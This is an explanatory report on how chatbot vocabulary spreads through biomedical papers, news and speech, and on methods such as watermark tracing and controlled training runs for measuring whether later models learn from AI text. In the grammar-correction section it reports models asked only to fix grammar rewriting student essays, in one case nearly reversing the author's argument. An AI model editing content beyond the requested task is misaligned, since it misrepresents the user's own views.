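Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for the words that people would have used anyway. If h is the share of human texts that would contain a word, and q is the share of all texts that do contain it, then the share of AI-assisted texts is at least

(q − h) ÷ (1 − h).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. The simple gap gives a floor of 17%, and the formula raises it to 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%. This is the same calculation as the correction for a detector's mistakes, with the word as the detector and h as its false-positive rate. The word's sensitivity is unknown, so the formula assumes the highest possible value, 100%, which makes the result a minimum.

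Holzwarth and colleagues calculated this floor for many groups of the 379 style words, discarded the groups that gave unstable results, and took the highest floor that remained. Nearly every text contained at least one word from the best groups, so they treat the highest floor as an estimate of the true share. They applied the method to 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, an archive of open-access biomedical papers.

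| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods section | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion section | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Main text (all four sections) | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% is the share of papers with signs of AI in any of the four main sections, not the share of their text that models wrote. In December, an estimated 40% of random 255-word passages from the main text, each about the length of an abstract, showed signs of AI, ranging from 32% in methods sections to 68% in discussions. The passage figures are closer to the share of AI-influenced text that would enter a training corpus, although a passage can count even if only one sentence was edited.

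In a simulation, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, which researchers otherwise have to project from 2022. The projection matters a lot when most human texts already contain one of the words. In a comparison of countries, 95% of papers from 2025 contained a word from a fixed list. The trend implied that about 84% would have done so without AI, which gives an estimate of 68%. If people had picked up some of the words themselves, so that 90% of unaided papers contained one, the estimate would fall to 50%.

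Holzwarth and colleagues think that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing. They cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for writing assistance. A recent study by Kyle Siler estimated that 57% of journal articles in 2025 were written with AI assistance. Holzwarth and colleagues consider this too low, because Siler's method assumes that human and AI-assisted papers never use the marker words at the same rate.

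Estimates of AI use in 2025 ranged from 28% for papers from the United Kingdom to 85% for those from South Korea. Authors who are less sure of their English may use AI more. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may instead use it just as often but notice and remove its odd words. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations because they detect only the words that remain after editing.

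### Words that fell after people noticed them

In March and April 2024, several studies named words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked these words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and other well-known examples began to decline in April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had linked to ChatGPT that month, kept becoming more common.

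They conclude that authors kept using chatbots but avoided the words that might give them away. Few readers would find a word as ordinary as "significant" suspicious, and the study that named it had attracted less attention. If authors had stopped using AI, both groups of words should have become less common.

Other researchers attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta answer that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it, especially as a new model would take time to affect finished papers. The timing favours their explanation, but they did not observe anyone editing a draft, and earlier updates to ChatGPT could have contributed.

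Authors can ask a model to avoid the words instead of removing them by hand. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became rarer but did not disappear. The detector Binoculars gave the original and revised abstracts similar scores, which suggests that it misses much AI editing.

Words also go in and out of fashion without AI. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) therefore compared nine overlapping three-year periods of computer science abstracts, the first starting in October 2014 and the last in October 2022. For each period they picked the 100 words whose frequency in the second year was most surprising given the first. A language model sorted these into style words and topic words, and the researchers counted how many of each rose and then fell. Far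 more style words rose and fell in the last period than in any earlier one, while the count for topic words changed much less.

This is good evidence that the rise and fall of so many style words is specific to the years since ChatGPT. It doesn't establish why the words fell, and Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may use them less. The test also counts how many words rose and then fell, rather than the proportion of rising words that later fell. If unusually many style words rose after 2022, as Kobak and colleagues found in biomedicine, unusually many could later fall even if each word was no more likely to fall than before.

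Jagadeesan and colleagues also analyse the incentives mathematically. In their theory, each author decides how much of the work to give to a model and how much to edit the result, and is penalised if a marker exceeds some threshold. The penalty could be a failed detector check or a reader's suspicion. Introducing the penalty never makes the marker more common, but it can lead some authors to use more AI. For example, someone might write unaided because chatbot prose has too many tics, even though the chatbot has slightly better arguments. If readers become so suspicious that this person has to edit even unaided prose, the tics matter less, because the editing will remove them anyway. The chatbot may then be the better choice. A marker such as "delve" could therefore become rarer while AI use increases.

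Most of the words that became more common in papers after 2022 have not fallen back. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 common English words in the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged and 199 declined, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen". Only 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

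Changes in the models clearly matter too. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had older and newer models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". "Together" became rarer in real abstracts and then quickly more common, probably because older models avoid it and newer ones favour it. Writers are unlikely to have avoided it deliberately, because the word is too ordinary for many readers to take as a sign of AI. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then fell almost to its earlier trend. Every model tested except GPT-5 nano favoured it, so authors may have switched to models like GPT-5 nano.

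### The same words in news and speech

Scientists may be unusual, since many write in a second language and have easy access to AI. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for similar changes in online news. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini completed up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 after being given their first halves. Juzek compared its completions with the original ones to find the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

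Juzek then compared how often the 20 words appeared in news from 2020–21 and from 2023–24. They became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The largest increases were in Romanian (88.9%), German (70.8%) and Czech (49.7%), and the increase in English was 25.5%. The largest decreases were in Persian (33.2%), Japanese (29.9%) and Korean (22.2%).

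The decreases may mean that journalists in those languages used AI less or used models with different habits. They may also have little to do with AI. The collection's mix of news sites changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this because the sentences aren't labelled by source. The software that identifies words is also less reliable in Japanese, Korean and Persian. The same problems could have inflated some of the increases. Every change in the study was statistically significant, but with billions of words, even a small change in the mix of sites would produce a significant result. The agreement among 26 languages is better evidence than the figure for any one of them.

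The word lists also depend on the choice of model. In English, GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of overused words had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 with the rankings from earlier GPT models, but only 0.46 with the ranking from Google's Gemini. If journalists working in a particular language preferred Gemini, their writing could have changed in ways that these lists would miss.

None of these counts can show whether a journalist used a chatbot or had picked up its vocabulary. Conversation is a better test of adoption, because people seldom read it from a script. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) compared "delve" with a synthetic control, a mix of other words weighted to follow the same trend before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" rose above its control in podcasts and in 360,445 talks on the YouTube channels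 of research institutions. For the talks, a placebo test put the chance of such a rise at about one in a hundred. "Boast", "swift" and "comprehend" rose in the talks too. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a thesis on how people try not to sound like chatbots, Mezeklieva (2026) puts the growth of such words in speech at roughly 25 to 50% a year.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared one group's writing and speech, using more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences. Words such as "significant" became more common in both. However, a speaker may have prepared a talk with a chatbot or may be repeating phrases from an AI-edited paper, so talks are weaker evidence of adoption than unscripted podcasts.

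Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also found that words associated with chatbots had become more common in unscripted speech. They chose podcasts about technology and science because they expected any change to appear there first. They doubt that the result holds for speech in general, and would expect no noticeable change in rural sermons. Together, the speech studies make it likely that some people have adopted chatbots' words, but mostly in groups that use chatbots a lot. Human-written text from those groups is no longer fully independent of the models.

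### What models change when asked to correct grammar

Many people who wouldn't publish an essay written by a chatbot still ask one to correct their own. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how much these corrections change an essay. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments, so the researchers knew how a person had responded to the same advice on the same draft. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

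The models changed the essays much more than the students did, even when asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits. When asked for minimal edits, the models raised the share of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut the share of pronouns by 31 to 56%. When the students revised their own work, the shares of most parts of speech changed by less than 5%. The models' revisions also consistently made the prose less personal and more formal, while the students' revisions had no common direction.

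Some of the edits changed the argument. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but dropped "perhaps".

The experts' comments often concerned claims and evidence, so a model given them and told to fix only grammar had conflicting instructions. This probably explains some of the rewriting but not all of it, because the essays generally changed more without the comments. The measure of meaning is also imperfect. It maps texts by a language model's representation of their sentences, so a change of style can move a text even if its argument stays the same. The counts of adjectives and pronouns don't have this problem.

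Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 with access to GPT-4o-mini, 28 used it for little or none of their text. The others produced essays with about half as many pronouns as those of people without access. They said the essays sounded less like them, but were about as satisfied with the results. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of these differences may come from the kind of people who rely on it heavily.

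People who are satisfied with an essay have little reason to edit out the model's habits. The grammar experiment makes this matter more, because those habits can enter texts whose authors believe they wrote every sentence themselves. But the experiment recorded only the changes the models proposed, not which ones an author would have accepted after reading them.

### Authors and a model that learn from each other

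If many people write with the same model and its developer retrains it on what they publish, the authors and the model change each other. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out where this leads. Each author in their theory has a preferred style, which never changes, and a level of conformity c between 0 and 1. In every round, the author moves part of the way toward

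(1 − c) · preferred style + c · model's style.

The model then moves part of the way toward the average style of the authors.

For example, suppose one author would naturally use "not X but Y" twice per 10,000 words and another six times. Both have a conformity of 0.5 and work with a model that uses it 20 times. The table shows the rates at which everyone settles if the model never changes, and if its developer keeps retraining it equally on both authors' writing.

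| Situation | First author | Second author | Model | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2 | 6 | – | 4 |
| Model never changes | 11 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| Model retrained on the authors | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Sharing a model halves the gap between the two authors' rates. Retraining then moves both rates a long way but leaves the gap at 2. Both final rates contain the same term, c times the model's rate, so subtracting one from the other cancels that term and leaves (1 − c) times the original gap, whatever the model's rate is.

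The model settles at 4 because that is the average of the authors' preferred rates. If the authors adjust fully in each round and the developer replaces the model each time, the model's rate goes from 20 to 12, 8, 6, 5 and so on. This sequence again follows Hardt's rule, with a feedback strength of 0.5 and a stable signal of 2, which is the authors' unchanging preferences.

The result matters for measurement because many studies look for AI's influence by testing whether people's writing has become more alike. Greater similarity could show that people share a model, but if they conformed to it equally, their writing would be just as similar whether or not developers retrained the model on that writing. To detect the feedback loop, researchers would have to track the norm that writers share, such as the average rate of "not X but Y", and check whether later models change with it.

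Equal conformity is a strong assumption. If the first author's conformity is 0.25 and the second's is 0.75, they settle at 6.5 and 16.5 with the unchanging model, so sharing a model widens the gap between them from 4 to 10. With retraining, they settle at 2.25 and 3.75, a gap of 1.5. Real authors probably differ this much. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. Papers from other countries contained the marker words less often before ChatGPT, but by 2025 the two groups were almost equal.

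The theory also assumes that the model learns only from its authors and its own earlier version, and reproduces their average without exaggeration. If preference tuning multiplied that average by 1.5 in every round, the model in the table would settle at 12 instead of 4, and the authors at 7 and 9, so the gap between them would still be 2. Personalised models would preserve more variety. For example, the gap would be about 2.7 if half of each update came from an author's own writing and half from the average.

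Thejaswi and colleagues also consider why authors conform. Reviewers may find standard prose clearer, so an author gains by moving toward the norm, but this makes every other author a little less distinctive. Authors have no reason to consider that loss, so if people value distinctiveness, the theory predicts more conformity than is best for the group. The researchers have tested their equations in simulations but have not yet fitted them to real writing.

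Writers in this theory can ignore the model or move toward it, but they can't move away from it the way the scientists who dropped "delve" apparently did. Mezeklieva studied this response by having participants edit a news article in turn to make it sound more human, each starting from the previous person's version. They competed against a simulated chatbot that had supposedly learned from the earlier edits. By their own judgment, participants kept finding ways to sound more human in every planned round. However, the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied, while their sentence structure showed no consistent change. Avoiding a model's style may therefore also make writing more uniform, since people can drop the same words without agreeing on new ones.

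### What a falling marker can mean

If we ignore people who adopt a word in their own writing, the word's surplus in published text is roughly the share of text that is AI-assisted, times the number of extra uses the model adds, times the fraction of those that survive editing. If half of all text is AI-assisted, the model adds four uses per 10,000 words and editors leave half of them, the surplus is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5, or one use per 10,000 words. Halving any one of the three factors would halve the surplus, so we cannot tell from that word's count alone which factor changed.

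Other words can help identify why "delve" declined in science. If people were using AI less, its markers should fall at the same time. Less AI use is a poor explanation, because 796 words surged and 71 fell back, and the estimates were still rising at the end of 2025. Better editing should mainly affect words that readers recognise as signs of AI, and the decline should start when those words become notorious, as the decline of "delve" did in April 2024. A changed model can affect any word, including ones nobody has thought to avoid, such as "together". Editing probably started the decline of "delve", and newer models that no longer favour the word have probably continued it.

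To test whether authors avoid "delve" or models have stopped adding it, researchers could have the models popular in each month revise the same set of old abstracts, as *Beyond Via* did with a smaller range of models. If a model still added "delve" while new papers written with its help lacked it, authors must have been removing the word or telling the model to avoid it. If the model had stopped adding it, that alone could explain the word's absence. The test would require knowing which models authors used, and papers rarely disclose this.

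The cause also affects what the next model learns. If authors delete "delve" but keep "significant", a model trained on their papers would learn most of the last model's habits, without its best-known words. If the developer has changed the model instead, its new habits enter the corpus, and researchers who keep counting the old markers will underestimate how much of the model's style people are publishing.

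## Whether the strength of the whole loop can be estimated

Visokay and colleagues infer from the growth of AI text on the web that earlier models "increasingly shape the conventions, style, and norms of newer ones". The inference is plausible, but they measured what web pages contain, not what later models learned from them. Other studies cover other links in the loop, each for a particular genre, model and year. Multiplying their results would give an estimate for the whole loop, but the errors would multiply too. If researchers knew the strength of each of the four links only to within a factor of 1.5, the product could be about five times too high or too low.

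Another approach is to ignore the separate links and look at how a habit changes from one model to the next.

### Estimating feedback from three successive models

Hardt proves that three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback strength β, provided that each model equals a constant stable signal plus β times the model before it. Subtracting one model's equation from the next model's removes the stable signal, because it is the same in both. What remains is

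next change = β · previous change.

β is therefore the ratio of two successive changes. Once β is known, the stable signal follows from the first two models:

s = second model − β · first model.

The series settles at s ÷ (1 − β), as long as β is between 0 and 1.

Suppose that three successive models use a marker 4.0, 6.4 and 7.84 times per thousand words. The changes are 2.4 and 1.44, so β is 1.44 ÷ 2.4 = 0.6. The stable signal is 6.4 − 0.6 × 4.0 = 4.0, and the end point is 4.0 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 10 times per thousand words. The method can be used before the series has settled. It also requires no access to a training corpus, which makes it attractive for commercial models.

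Hardt also gives a formula that combines many outputs into one estimate. It assumes that they all have the same β, which is probably not true of markers. If a second marker rose by 1.0 and then by 0.1, its own ratio would be 0.1, but combining it with the first marker would give 0.53, because the formula gives more weight to larger changes. Calculating a separate ratio for each marker is safer.

Even then, the estimate is sensitive to counting errors, because it divides one difference by another. With a sample of 160,000 words from each model, each of the three rates in the example would have a standard error of roughly 0.2 uses per thousand words, and β could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Longer samples would reduce this error, but not the chance differences between training runs of the same model.

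### What else changes between models

More seriously, the method attributes every change to feedback. Suppose people start to use the marker more for reasons unrelated to the models, which adds 1 to the stable signal before the third model's training. That model then uses the marker 8.84 times per thousand words instead of 7.84. β is still 0.6, and the series would settle at 12.5. But the changes are 2.4 and 2.44, and their ratio of 1.02 would mean that the habit grows without limit.

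The table adds two more invented cases. In both, models at first triple the rate in their corpus and write a fifth of that corpus, so β is again 0.6.

| What changes before the third model | Rates of the three models | Estimated β | True β for the third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0, 6.4, 7.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| People use the marker more | 4.0, 6.4, 8.84 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Models write a quarter of the corpus | 4.0, 6.4, 8.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
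| New tuning cuts the model's rate by a quarter | 4.0, 6.4, 5.88 | −0.22 | 0.45 |

Hardt acknowledges that if the stable signal or β changes over time, the ratio no longer isolates β unless researchers know something about how it changed. With commercial models, many things change at once. A company may filter its data differently, hire new judges for preference tuning, train a larger model that learns rare patterns better, or add more synthetic text. Developers have a strong reason to add synthetic text. Hugging Face, the company behind the FineWeb corpus, cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which a corpus with about 30% rephrased text sped up pretraining five- to tenfold. Even with the same filters, a new corpus can differ from the last because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the crawlers covered different parts of the web.

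The equation assumes that a model learns only from the stable signal and the model just before it, but a real corpus also contains text from older models and from other companies' models. With two companies, there are four feedback strengths to estimate, because each company's model affects both its own successor and the other company's. Hardt's more general equations imply that separating these strengths would take at least four successive models from each company, with everything else held constant.

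Existing comparisons of old and new models don't provide the necessary data. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) gave the same prompts to a group of models mostly from 2024 and a group of current ones, so the prompts don't account for any difference between them. But the groups contain different models, and two dates give only one change, so a ratio of changes can't be calculated.

### Similarity and structure in published text

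Researchers could look for the loop in published text instead of in models. A common measure is how similar texts by different people have become, but it can miss the loop entirely. This is because retraining can shift the norm that writers share without changing how much they differ from one another, as Thejaswi and colleagues' theory predicts.

*Future of AI Models* (2025) uses a measure of this kind to look for approaching model collapse. It converts English Wikipedia articles from successive years of Common Crawl into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates how similar pairs of articles are. Using only Wikipedia keeps the mix of websites constant, but Wikipedia's editors enforce a house style, and articles on related subjects resemble each other whoever wrote them. Greater similarity would therefore be weak evidence of AI text, and it would not show that any model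 had learned from such text.

Riis's divergence measures structure instead, by comparing the blocks of words in a corpus with those that a short-memory model trained on it would generate. In the earlier example, where a model predicts each digit of the sequence 001001001 from only the previous one, the divergence for three-digit blocks is 0.67 bits. The divergence would fall to zero if the model's output replaced the original sequence.

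A fall in this divergence would suggest that published text was losing structure that depends on longer context. But the measure could easily miss the spread of a short pattern such as "not X but Y", which could become three times as common without much change in how well a short-memory model imitates the corpus. A steady divergence wouldn't mean that the loop is weak, either. In Riis's simulation with a publishing standard, the corpus settled under the influence of its own output while the divergence stayed well above zero.

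Riis calculated the divergence exactly for an alphabet of five symbols. The same calculation is impossible for ordinary prose, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word blocks, far more than any corpus could contain. A practical substitute would be to train two models, one that uses only a few preceding words as context and one that uses whole pages, and measure each year how much better the second predicts new text.

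### Tracing model text into a later model

Hidden marks in a model's output can provide direct evidence that a later model trained on it. Google researchers used such marks long before ChatGPT because they worried that their translation system would learn from its own translations on the web, according to *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022).

These marks, called watermarks, are statistical patterns that depend on a secret key. In one common design, the key and the last few tokens select a new random quarter of the vocabulary at each step, called the green list. The program then raises the odds of choosing a green token, for example by a factor of 20. About a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text are green, but the share is much higher in watermarked text. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

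Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a model that trains on watermarked text picks up the watermark. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions with answers, both with and without a watermark. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 1 on sets with between 0% and 100% watermarked text. To test each copy, they ran watermarked text through it and checked whether it predicted green tokens, the ones the watermark favours, more often than chance would allow.

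With 5% of the training text watermarked, the pattern was clear enough that an uncontaminated model would produce it less than once in 100,000 tests. The researchers needed only similar texts from the same source, not the exact texts the model had trained on. With the exact texts, 1% was enough. When they had neither the exact texts nor the model's predictions for each token, only its written answers, they needed about 10%. They conclude that training on text without a watermark can be detected only with both the training texts and full access to the model.

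The test can easily give false alarms. A model may predict a green token just because it is copying a phrase from the watermarked text in its context. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude such repetitions, the test on written answers produced overwhelming evidence that a model had trained on watermarked text when it had not. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns that if the watermark is not applied token by token, a model that writes like the watermarked one can also predict green tokens more often than expected, even if it never trained on watermarked text.

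The trace weakens with further training but can remain detectable. Fine-tuning a second time on human-written conversations raised the probability of a chance result from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), a trace remained after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, although the probability rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶.

At least one watermark in commercial use also leaves a trace in models trained on watermarked text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to mathematical problems, using three watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. They then trained a smaller model on about 2,000 of the solutions from each version, and all three watermarks were detectable in it. Google could in principle use such a test to find out whether it had trained a new Gemini model on an older one's answers.

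A positive result would show that one model's text reached another, but not how strongly the new model picked up the old one's habits. The tiny probabilities do not measure influence, because they shrink as researchers score more tokens. To estimate the share of watermarked text, researchers would have to train comparison models on known shares and see which one matched. Even the correct share would not give β, which also depends on how much the new model exaggerates or suppresses each habit.

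A habit can also spread with little or no watermark. An editor who rewrites most of a paragraph but keeps its "rather than" removes much of the watermark, and someone who has picked up "delve" from a chatbot passes it on with none. The experiments also used fine-tuning on small, concentrated sets of examples. In pretraining, the watermarked text would be spread thinly across a far larger corpus, along with text from companies that use different keys or none.

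Mansour and Heckel's classifier for recognising a model's training corpus needs no watermark. Researchers could train a similar classifier to distinguish chatbot text from human web text, then apply it to a base model's output to estimate how much chatbot text the model had learned from. But Mansour and Heckel's classifier struggled when its sources overlapped. It assigned some output to C4, a filtered set of web pages, although the model had trained on a broader web collection that contains C4. AI-edited pages overlap with human ones in a similar way. Mansour and Heckel also say the method has a fundamental problem with corpora that mix the same sources in different proportions, as web corpora from successive years largely do.

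### Running the loop under controlled conditions

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building the loop themselves, as Taori and Hashimoto did before ChatGPT's release. In each round, they added m new examples labelled or written by humans and k labelled or written by a model to a growing pool, then trained a new model on the whole pool. They tracked one measurable behaviour, such as how often the model labelled people in photographs as women.

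They prove that the loop is stable if each model stays close to its training data. If no model's rate ever differs from the rate in its data by more than an error e, then the models never move further from the original human rate than

((m + k) ÷ m) · e.

The limit is e ÷ (1 − λ), where λ is the models' share of the new examples, so it has the same form as Hardt's end point. The limit is 2e when models supply half of the new examples and 5e when they supply 80%.

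The theorem is hard to apply to a habit whose rate each model multiplies. In the earlier example, the first model used "not X but Y" at three times the human rate, an error of 2, and models wrote a fifth of each corpus. If every later model had the same error, the limit would be 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 above the human rate, or 3.5 times that rate. The rate actually settles at six times the human rate, because the error grows as the corpus changes. Taori and Hashimoto also estimated the error from the first model and acknowledge that this estimate can be too low.

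Their experiments show how much the outcome depends on this error. In one experiment, half of the training pictures showed dogs, and the classifier reproduced that proportion well. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, even though models labelled 80% of the new pictures. Another experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models labelled 80% of the new photographs and 95% when they labelled half.

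In the third experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences from the web, and models wrote 80% of the new completions in each round. The models used either nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the more likely words, or beam search, which looks for the most probable completion overall. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because the repetitive completions contained many of them. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the limit they had estimated.

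This is unusually direct evidence that a loop can amplify a countable feature of writing. It also fits the idea that amplification depends on exaggeration, since beam search favours whatever is already most probable. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to present chatbots, because beam search is an extreme way to choose words. The pool also grew from 20,000 to 85,000 texts during the experiment, which can change a model's output even without feedback.

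Amplification sometimes meant a decrease. With beam search, the share of completions that a classifier judged toxic fell from 14.5% to about 11.5%. The rate for human completions was 23%, so the models started below it and moved further away, as the stable-signal theory predicts for habits that models underuse.

Taori and Hashimoto held human writing fixed and added every selected model output to the next training pool, whether or not anyone would have published it. They leave for future work how human behaviour changes and how people choose what to post. Their loop therefore omits editing and the shortcut in which people pick up a model's habits.

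### An experiment that would isolate the loop

A better experiment would combine this control with real web text. Researchers would take dated crawls from before and after ChatGPT's release and process them all the same way. They would make three versions of each later crawl: one with its AI-assisted text, one without it, and one with that text replaced by human text from before ChatGPT. They would train identically designed small models from scratch on each version several times, to show how much results vary by chance.

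Removing AI text also shrinks the corpus and changes its mix of genres. The version with replacements can correct for this if the replacement pages match the removed ones in length, topic and kind of site. They would still be older, and might lack words that people had recently adopted for reasons unrelated to AI. If a habit became rarer whether the AI text was replaced or only removed, neither the missing genres nor the age of the replacements would be a likely explanation.

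A detector may also flag human pages because they sound like a chatbot. Removing those pages would lower the rate of chatbot habits in a model trained on the rest, even if none of the original pages were AI text. Researchers could estimate this effect by removing the flagged pages from a crawl made before ChatGPT and training a model on what was left. Nearly all the flags in such a crawl would be mistakes.

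Researchers should choose the markers before training any models, because among thousands of words, some would differ in frequency between the versions by chance. The list could include "delve", "not X but Y" and promotional adjectives, along with ordinary words that chatbots use about as often as people do. Each model would continue the same openings in several genres, before and after identical tuning.

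So far, this would measure only how existing AI text affects the next model. To estimate β, the researchers would need to change the earlier model and measure how much of the change reappeared in later ones. They could train two parallel series of models, with the same human text in both. A model that often uses a marker would write part of the first corpus in one series, and a model that seldom uses it would write the corresponding pages in the other. After that, the AI text in each series would come from its own latest model.

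This design solves the problem that made the three-model estimate fail. In Hardt's equations, a change in people's own writing affects both series equally, so subtracting one series from the other removes it. Suppose one series goes from 4.0 to 6.4 to 8.84, as in the case where people's use rises before the third model. With the same human text, a second series that starts at 9.0 would go to 9.4 and then 10.64. The gap between them shrinks from 5.0 to 3.0 to 1.8, so both steps give the correct β of 0.6.

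The result would apply to the conditions in the laboratory. The researchers could include editing by paying people to revise the models' drafts as they would for publication. Including readers who adopt a chatbot's vocabulary would be much harder, because the change may take years and researchers can't easily keep two groups of readers apart.

No one appears to have published a run of the full experiment, but several projects have built parts of it. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained 12 models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models share a design and a training budget, so differences between them come mainly from their data. Each run took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At that rate, running the full experiment three times on each of three versions of three crawls, or 27 runs, would take about 54,000 GPU-hours,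 a little more than twice the total for *DatedGPT*.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained larger models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on FineWeb in date order and released a version for the end of each year up to 2024. These are less suitable for isolating the loop, because later versions have trained on more text as well as newer text. The TiMaGPT series could serve as a control. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), it has 12 small models trained on Wikipedia and news, with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Any trend in their writing would show how much a marker can change from year to year with almost no chatbot text in the data.

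The projects were mainly meant to keep a model from knowing about later events, which matters when someone tests it on past forecasts. They did not compare versions of the same crawl with and without AI text. But researchers could now count markers in the output of the DatedGPT models. If the use of "delve" changed little across the earlier base models but rose sharply in those with 2023 and 2024 cutoffs, the increase would have come from the corpus. Researchers could not tell from the count alone whether it came from AI-assisted pages or from people who had picked up the word.

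Hugging Face came closer to testing the effect of AI text itself, and reports "no degradation" from AI text that occurs naturally on the web. But Hugging Face's *FineWeb* explains that the team judged data by training small models and scoring them on benchmark tasks. A model could score just as well on those tasks while using "not X but Y" three times as often. Counting markers in the text those models write would add little work to the same kind of test.
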